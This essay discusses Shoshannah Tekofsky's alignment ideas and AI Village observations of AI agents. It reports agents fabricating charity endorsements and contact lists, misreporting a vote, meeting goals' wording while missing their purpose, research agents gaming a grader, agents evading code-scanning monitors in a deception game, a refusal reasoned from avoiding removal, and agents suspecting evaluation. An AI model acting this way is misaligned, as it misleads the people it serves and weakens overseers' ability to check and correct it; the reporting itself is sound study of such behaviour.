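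Tekofsky explains generality with a ball. Somebody might learn that a blue ball falls when pushed off a table, and still be surprised when a green ball or a blue cube does the same. A more general learner knows that things fall whatever their colour or shape. The learner then finds out that some objects float, and how weight and height affect a fall. Eventually the learner understands gravity, including why things fall at different speeds on different planets. Each successive pattern is further from anything the learner has seen, but applies to more of what it may see in future.

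This knowledge doesn't determine how the learner uses it. Someone who understands gravity can use it to catch a falling vase or to drop one on someone. If f becomes −f, the same search finds the worst option as efficiently as it found the best. Tekofsky assumes that motivation is independent of intelligence. If so, developers can make an AI more general, change its algorithm or add more AIs to a team without learning whether the system has the right goal.

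The assumption also gives her something to look for in people, who are intelligent and often help each other. If intelligence doesn't explain the helping, some other part of the human mind must, and researchers might be able to describe that part separately. In July 2022 she had still hoped that intelligence came with a kindness that lasts even when its holder has absolute power. If it did, there would be less need to copy anything from people, since a sufficiently intelligent AI would become kind on its own.

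Caring may be hard to separate from intelligence in practice. A parent needs intelligence to recognise a child, work out why it is crying and remember what helped last time. An algorithm for caring that relies on these abilities might behave quite differently in an AI that models people in another way.

### How groups become intelligent

Tekofsky compares humanity to a single organism and calls its combined problem-solving ability collective human intelligence. In this comparison, some people act as neurons some of the time, although they are far more independent than neurons in a brain. She thinks the collective grew to its present size because enough people are sufficiently aligned with each other enough of the time. Its intelligence should depend on how many people it contains, what they are like, and how well they coordinate.

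Her evidence for the importance of coordination comes from Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010), who gave groups of people a range of tasks to do together. Tekofsky reports that a group's performance correlated at 0.26 with its members' average social sensitivity, 0.15 with their average intelligence and 0.19 with the intelligence of the cleverest member.

All three correlations are weak. Squaring them shows that social sensitivity accounted for about 7% of the variation between groups, average intelligence for 2% and highest intelligence for 4%. The p-values Tekofsky quotes also imply a standard error of roughly 0.07 to 0.08 for each correlation, so the gap between 0.26 and 0.19 could easily be chance. Woolley and colleagues measured social sensitivity by asking people to judge emotions from photographs of eyes. She treats this as an intuitive ability to coordinate a group, which is a generous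 interpretation.

One reader of *United We Align* linked to a paper that failed to replicate the work, and doubted that the original research was sound. Tekofsky answered "Well damn" and promised to look into it, but the essay still gives the correlations without a warning.

Later research is divided. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) ran three studies with 312 people and found that individual intelligence accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups. Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues (2021) then pooled 22 studies covering 1,356 groups and found that how a group worked together predicted its collective intelligence better than its members' skill did. The idea that coordination matters therefore still has support, but the 2010 correlations are a weak basis for an entire research agenda.

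Her other main example was FoldIt, a computer game in which players solved protein-folding problems that had defeated specialists for years. Tekofsky thought such a game could avoid the usual problem of large organisations, where each new member makes it harder to coordinate everyone else. All players get the same rewards, and their small contributions add up to a solution. She writes that output grew in line with the number of players, although AlphaFold, an AI system, later overtook them at working out existing protein structures.

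A reader wanted a game like FoldIt for alignment. FoldIt can score a folded protein immediately, but nobody has a formula for scoring a proposal to align an AI. Tekofsky says the method suits problems that people can divide into small parts and reward effectively, and alignment may not meet either condition. If the score were wrong, thousands of players would also be very good at Goodharting it, raising their scores without improving their proposals.

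### Modelling interhuman alignment

The most ambitious of Tekofsky's six proposed experiments, "Modeling Interhuman Alignment", would look for algorithms behind people's willingness to help each other. She suggested that human cooperation might give engineers a starting template for alignment, just as brains gave them the idea of connecting artificial neurons in deep learning.

She planned to begin with the bond between parent and child. Researchers have suggested that the neural basis of mothers' bonds with their children underlies all pair-bonding in mammals. Pregnancy and birth help start the bond, but foster mothers develop similar caregiving behaviour, so behaviour must contribute too. The hormone oxytocin is also involved, and mother and child show the bond by responding to each other and synchronising their behaviour.

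Tekofsky would first review the neuroscience and cognitive science of this bond. She would then model the structures that produce emotional alignment between two agents, trying several kinds of model, such as the agents economists use and the Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow simple rules. Finally, she would do the same for three other phenomena: people's willingness to wirehead (stimulate their own reward directly), how a group's emotions and beliefs converge, and how people keep their emotions in balance.

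A very simple model of the first bond might have the parent value their own welfare plus the child's welfare multiplied by a weight w, which increases with every act of care. The parent then gives up something worth c to give the child a benefit b whenever w × b is greater than c. With w at 0.1, a parent wouldn't lose sleep worth 5 points to spare the child 20 points of distress, because 0.1 × 20 is 2. If months of care raised w to 0.5, the parent would get up, because 0.5 × 20 is 10. This model would explain how foster parents become attached, and it adds a learning rule to the emotional empathy in her first hypothesis.

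But other rules could predict the same behaviour. A parent might get up at night from love, or because the neighbours would hear the crying and disapprove. Computational psychologists judge a model by its predictions, and these two models make different predictions only when the neighbours are away. An AI that behaves well during training poses the same problem. Even a faithful copy of parental love might be unsuitable for an AI, since parents favour their own children over other people's and often overrule what the children want.

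Tekofsky is also inconsistent about what she wants to model. She first defines interhuman alignment as an instinctive and emotional desire to help, and excludes conscious trade. In the experiment, however, it covers both conscious and subconscious ways people align their goals, beliefs and emotions. Groupthink fits the second definition but not the first, because people who talk each other into a mistake aren't helping anyone. She expected the project to produce some insight but probably nothing that would directly align an AGI, with a breakthrough only in the best case.

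Several existing approaches also take people as a guide, and she explained how hers differs. Shard theory describes a person's values as a collection of learned influences, each active in particular situations. She objected that it models individuals and that nobody had connected it to established psychology or neuroscience. Research on brain-like AGI, such as the work by Steven Byrnes that readers had compared with her first hypothesis, is closer to her plan. But it starts from how the brain works, while she wanted algorithms that predict how people behave towards each other.

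Factored cognition divides a difficult question into smaller ones and gives at least some of them to AI assistants, which then need to be aligned themselves. Tekofsky instead wanted people to do all the essential thinking. Cyborgism pairs a researcher with a language model and leaves the goals and long-term planning to the human. She noted that it avoids making the AI more of an agent, but that its methods could also speed up work on more capable AI.

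Of her five other experiments, one would recruit eminent thinkers from unrelated fields, another would identify the traits of good alignment researchers, a third would train people in those traits, and a fourth would build tools for sharing ideas. The fifth would give each member of a crowd a differently altered copy of an AI's plan, and the members would improve their copies step by step while communicating with one another. The aim is for nobody to act on a plan that humans cannot reconstruct, although she admitted that the crowd might reconstruct a deception along with the plan.

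### Whether humanity is aligned

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher and forecaster, accepted that humanity is far better than any individual at building rockets, but not that it is more intelligent in every way. He thought humanity arguably did worse than an average person at pursuing long-term goals, setting priorities, settling emotionally loaded questions and thinking quickly. He was confident that a handful of the most sensible people, alone on an island with the relevant weapons and computers, would easily avoid nuclear war and unaligned AGI. Tekofsky agreed "wholeheartedly" and added his comment to *United We Align* as a footnote.

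Tekofsky conceded more here than a footnote suggests. Her definition of intelligence requires a criterion for the best option, and Kokotajlo's examples are mostly failures to choose one criterion and stick to it. Humanity may be a good model of how agents combine their abilities but a poor model of how an agent pursues a goal.

Another reader thought it circular to assume that collective human intelligence is aligned, since humanity may yet build an AI that kills everyone. Tekofsky apparently replied that people must have some mechanisms of alignment, because otherwise they could not cooperate well enough to have a collective intelligence. That argument starts from cooperation that anyone can observe, so it isn't circular.

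People also cooperate because they are paid or fear punishment, and Tekofsky's first definition excludes such calculation. By her own account, FoldIt succeeds partly because it gives players the right incentives. So the existence of science and rockets doesn't show how much of human cooperation comes from the instincts she wanted to copy. This matters for AI because payment and punishment work best on agents that still need other people, and a superhuman AI might not.

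A third person defended humanity by appealing to intent alignment. On this view, people intend not to wipe themselves out, and if they build a deadly AI anyway, it will be a failure of capability, because they couldn't tell which designs were safe.

The defence works for a developer who makes an honest mistake, but less well for the race that Tekofsky described to Akash. In that race, a company might know that AGI is dangerous and build it anyway because a rival would otherwise build it first. Better knowledge of AI designs wouldn't necessarily stop that company. Even if every developer wanted humanity to survive, their separate decisions could still kill everyone.

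## What running agents have shown about pursuing goals

In her early essays, Tekofsky had to guess how an AI would treat a goal that people gave it. Since April 2025, she and her colleagues at Sage have given open-ended goals to AI agents in the AI Village, watched what they do, and published the results. These agents are far weaker than the AGI she wrote about in 2022, but some already abandon their goals or take them too literally.

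### How the AI Village works

Each agent is a language model connected to its own Linux computer, the internet, an email account and a group chat with the other agents. *How the AI Village works* (Binksmith, 2026) describes the loop that runs each agent. The model receives a prompt containing its instructions, the current goal, its own notes and the latest events. It replies with an action, such as a click or a chat message. A server carries out the action, takes a screenshot and sends a new prompt.

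The model remembers nothing between prompts except what the prompt contains. After every 40 actions, the software encourages the agent to write down whatever it wants to keep, and the agent then starts afresh with the updated notes. When the notes get too long, the agent has to shorten them. The notes carry over from one goal to the next, so what an agent knows about its past is a summary it has rewritten many times.

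The Village has grown steadily. The 2025 figures below come from Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (2026), and the June 2026 figures come from Binksmith. In the last row, the number of agents comes from the AI Village team, and the hours come from *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (2026) by Christine Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer.

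| Period | Agents | Hours per weekday |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 4 | 2 |
| July–September 2025 | 7 | 3 |
| October–December 2025 | 10 | 4–5 |
| June 2026 | more than 15 | 4 |
| Late August 2026 | 27, plus 11 in a side Village | 8 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro joined on 24 April 2025. AI Digest's page on the model lists 2,038 active hours and 358,414 actions on its computer since then.

At first, any viewer could write in the group chat. Viewers helped agents that were stuck, sent them on random quests and sometimes trolled them. Sage closed the chat to viewers in the summer of 2025, by July according to Tekofsky and in August according to Binksmith. Staff now send a message to start each goal and perhaps one to four more during the week.

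### Keeping to a goal

Tekofsky's review covers 16 goals and 19 models from April to December 2025, with each goal lasting 20 to 80 hours. Two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5, neglected their goals for weeks to work on spreadsheets. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks failing to list a product for sale because it kept misclicking, and published a plea for help in which it described itself as trapped. Among their successors, Tekofsky had not seen GPT-5.2 abandon a goal, and Gemini 3 Pro carried on after setbacks.

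Progress since then has been uneven. In January 2026, when the goal was to elect a leader, the GPT agents turned to building election infrastructure. In late August, the AI Village team reported that many agents still drifted over time and that some hardly responded to the stated goal.

The team compared the Village with an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 of OpenAI's research agents had been running, and those involved mostly had impossible tasks. They organised themselves around a leader and looked for ways to game the grader. Village agents have not resorted to desperate strategies when given tasks the team considers impossible, such as reducing global poverty and suffering. The team suspects this is because nobody rewards or selects the Village agents for success. That would fit Tekofsky's old worry about reward, but the team admits it chose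 its comparisons with hindsight.

Results are a poor guide to how well an agent pursues a goal. In spring 2025, the agents raised about $2,000 for charity. Tekofsky (2026) reports in *More capable AI, less money raised* that more capable models tried again a year later and raised $510. Their fundraising page, *AI Village Turns 1*, had a target of $5,000. Viewers had given most of the money in 2025, and she thinks the total fell mainly because fewer people followed along in 2026. *AI agents raised $2,000 for EA charities* raises the possibility that some of the 2025 donors gave out of pity. The 2026 agents built several websites and made a promotional video, but they advertised mostly to other AIs, which were unlikely to donate.

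Other agents followed the literal wording of a goal but missed its purpose. When the goal was an empty inbox, Gemini 3 Pro archived every email at once. In a chess tournament, the only checkmates came from agents that let Stockfish, a chess program, choose their moves.

AI Village's *AIs finetune their own leader* (2026) describes how Sage asked a group of agents to train a leader according to their own vision. The agents chose a model so small that it could post in the chat but not use any other tool. Staff then told them to use the most capable model they could train, Kimi K2.6. The agents trained it on 22 examples, which mostly taught it a decisive style of giving orders. They then followed it for 20 hours while they built a dashboard. They could have voted it out at any time, but never did.

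Tekofsky compares these agents to a student Goodharting an assignment. The comparison is loose, because nobody was scoring them, but they met the wording of the request with as little work as possible. In 2025 the agents had made the opposite mistake, planning a human-subjects experiment with 90 conditions and more than 200 participants when they had no laboratory or money. They eventually recruited 39 people for a version without a control condition.

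### How a rejection became an endorsement

One episode from autumn 2025 shows how a false belief can develop. The goal was to reduce global poverty as much as possible. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* (2025), also by Tekofsky, follows the emails:

1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 built an online tool that checks which benefits a person is eligible for, and the Claude agents started emailing charities about it.
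2. Heifer International answered Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 separately, and declined both times.
3. Opus 4.1 understood its answer. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the charity must have reviewed the tool, and told the group chat that Heifer had "validated" it.
4. Opus 4.1's notes then contained both the rejection and Sonnet 4.5's claim.
5. Over dozens of emails, the agents exaggerated the claim further. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable, Haiku 4.5 that it had adopted the tool, and Opus 4.1 that it was deploying the tool globally.

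The Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks, including a second batch about a puzzle game. Most contained false claims, and only a few dozen reached anyone because the agents had made up most of the addresses.

The first misreading and the made-up claims came from the models. With the same tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven truthful emails, while GPT-5 sent seven that included made-up endorsements. Seven emails may be too few to judge by, because the Claude agents' emails about the puzzle game mostly went wrong only after the first five or ten. The agents also made things up about the game without Sonnet 4.5's mistake. No charity had misled them about it, but Sonnet 3.7 still wrote testimonials from fictional teachers.

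The architecture spread the error through the chat, which carried it to every agent, and through Opus 4.1's notes, which put it back into every prompt. The notes also included the rejection, but nothing reconciled the two. If each new summary has a 5% chance of exaggerating a claim and nothing corrects it, the chance of at least one exaggeration after 20 summaries is about 64%. Tekofsky compares the process to the agents playing Telephone with themselves. They received almost no replies from outside, so there was little to correct their errors.

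Human helpers contributed very little. Staff set an enormous goal and gave the agents email accounts, but no viewers were in the chat to suggest the tool or the false claims, and nobody checked the emails before the agents sent them. Staff later told the agents not to send unsolicited messages, and must now approve any message to someone who has not written to the agents first.

### False claims and motives

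Tekofsky found no sign in the Claude agents' written reasoning that they meant to exaggerate. In November 2025 she wrote that the team had not yet noticed any agent expressing an intention to lie and then lying. The team then reviewed 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did so, for example by reporting a fake URL.

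That is about one summary in 1,700, but it is not the rate of false claims, because the search counted only stated intentions and would miss cases like the Heifer emails. In August 2026 the team wrote that it had never caught the Claude agents cheating for a higher score, but the emails show that the agents were not always truthful in other respects.

o3's behavior is harder to judge. It told the other agents about a 93-person contact list that did not exist, and they lost more than eight hours to it. When viewers asked for the result of a vote on its leadership, o3 reported a win without checking. Sonnet 3.7 checked and found that nine of the 13 votes were against o3.

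Looking for an innocent explanation, Tekofsky gave agents in a side Village fresh memories and asked them to open a Twitter account. When o3 could not do it, it made up a username and password as placeholders. She found that in the main Village it had often invented details like these, forgotten it had done so and started to treat them as real. "It fooled itself", she says in Thing of Things' interview, *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests* (2026). This may well explain the contact list, but it explains the vote less well, because o3 seems to have made up the result on the spot.

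In the interview, Tekofsky compares her work to psychology, which uses people's behaviour to predict what they will do, and interpretability research to neuroscience. When she calls o3 manipulative, she means that it looks that way to an observer, and she makes no claim about what it intends or experiences.

The agents' descriptions of themselves need similar caution. When Sage asked them to take as many personality tests as possible, the Claude agents decided what personality they had and picked answers to match. The OpenAI models rushed through with neutral answers. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro consulted its notes about what it had done. A personality test might therefore measure how a model tries to present itself, or how quickly it tries to finish.

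Tekofsky draws hypotheses about alignment from such observations. One is that a well-behaved agent must also be able to resist a badly behaved one. In the January 2026 election, the agents chose DeepSeek-V3.2, and some voted for it because it was already ahead. By August the team considered DeepSeek the most misaligned model in the Village because it had duped other agents more often than any other model they tested.

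### A game of deception

In March 2026 Sage made deception part of the goal. In *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* (2026), Tekofsky describes how 12 agents built a role-playing game together. Each day, every agent secretly rolled a die, and any agent that rolled a 1 had to slip a reference to an egg into the game. The others could call up to four meetings a day and vote out a suspect.

Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 succeeded without being noticed, both on their second attempt. The other agents had written programs to scan new code for words related to eggs, so Opus 4.6 used a visual shape instead. Haiku 4.5 announced its plan in the group chat.

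The agents also convicted GPT-5, which was never a saboteur. DeepSeek-V3.2 turned irregular spaces in GPT-5's code into a string of Es and Gs and took this for a hidden egg, and every other agent voted with it. Kozobarich describes the reverse mistake, in which Sonnet 4.5 accidentally admitted in the chat that it was a saboteur and then denied doing so. Another agent produced the logs, but by the end of the day the group had lost confidence in the logs. Both mistakes weaken the case for Tekofsky's 2022 proposal to have several AIs keep one another in check.

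The rules required deception, so the game measured the agents' ability to deceive rather than their inclination to. It can't be used to rank the models either, because it lasted nine days, according to AI Digest, which gave each agent about a one in five chance of never rolling a 1. Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.2 never did.

Sonnet 4.6 refused to be a saboteur. It called the decision ethical, but it reasoned that the others might vote it out and stop it from building the game. This reminded Tekofsky of an AI that refuses to be switched off.

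### Objections to the Village as evidence

Most of these findings come from a single run. Each model has one instance and one set of notes, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's troubles might come from the model or from early misclicks that it kept reading about in its notes. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that by July 2026 Gemini had written a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" about an adversary in its system. Tekofsky raises the problem of single instances herself and calls the findings existence proofs, which show that something can happen but not how often.

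In *My pitch for the AI Village* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, who had suggested the project to Sage, announced a $100,000 donation. A commenter raised another objection, that people in AI safety circles were helping the agents. The agents had asked Lighthaven, a venue with ties to those circles, to host an event. Lighthaven declined, partly because hosting the event would have felt fake. A member of the team mostly agreed with the commenter, but argued that asking sympathetic people for help is a useful skill if the agents think of it themselves. He doubted that they could do so yet without viewers suggesting it.

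Another critic, who had watched the agents for months, thought they were so lovable that people would probably conclude they were harmless. Kokotajlo replied that he had not intended the Village as a scary demonstration, and that if it made people expect slower progress, they might be right. He was more worried that its scaffold, the software connecting a model to its tools, made the models look less capable than they were. The team later ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in a different scaffold for four months and noticed no major difference, though this was an informal judgement about one model.

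The Village's makers mainly defend it as a way to show a broad audience what current agents can do with an open-ended goal. An uncontrolled run is enough to show this, but not to explain why an agent behaves as it does. Researchers can now request the full data, and AI Digest offers grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for analysing it, so outsiders can at least check whether the published episodes are typical.

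### Whether behaviour can reveal a goal

Even a controlled experiment might not settle what an agent is aiming at. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard consider two ways of finding out: observing an agent's behaviour and looking for goals in a model's internal states. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively.

Any behaviour fits some goal perfectly, which makes it difficult to judge how goal-directed an agent is. If an agent spends a week on a spreadsheet, an observer can define a goal that gives 1 point for exactly those actions and 0 for anything else, and the agent gets a perfect score. Observers can exclude such contrived goals, but they have to decide which goals are plausible, and their judgement of the agent depends on that decision. GPT-5 was barely goal-directed if its goal was the one Sage had set,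 but strongly goal-directed if its goal was a well-kept spreadsheet.

The opposing view is that observers can learn more by changing the agent's situation. *Discovering Agents*, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2022), defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. Sonnet 4.6's refusal to be a saboteur could be tested this way. If Sage let saboteurs keep building the game after being caught, an agent that had refused in order to keep building should now accept the role, while one that objected to sabotage should still refuse.

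Suppose each explanation starts with a 50% probability, and that the first kind of agent would accept 90% of the time and the second kind 20%. If the agent accepts, the probability of the first explanation rises to about 82%. But Sonnet 4.6 later played the saboteur without hesitation under the original rules, so it may not have had a stable goal of either kind.

In a simpler intervention, Sage stopped agents from sharing information during a contest to play the most games. The agents stayed with the first game they found, whereas in an earlier run with a group chat they had copied those that were winning and scored higher as a result. The goal was the same in both runs, so a change in how agents pursue a goal need not mean a change in what they want.

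Interventions do not fully resolve Rajcic and Søgaard's objection, because someone still has to choose which goals to compare. Interventions also work less well on an agent that suspects it is being tested. By late 2025, the Village's agents more often assumed they were in training or under evaluation, and Gemini 3 Pro referred in its reasoning to the date "in this simulation".
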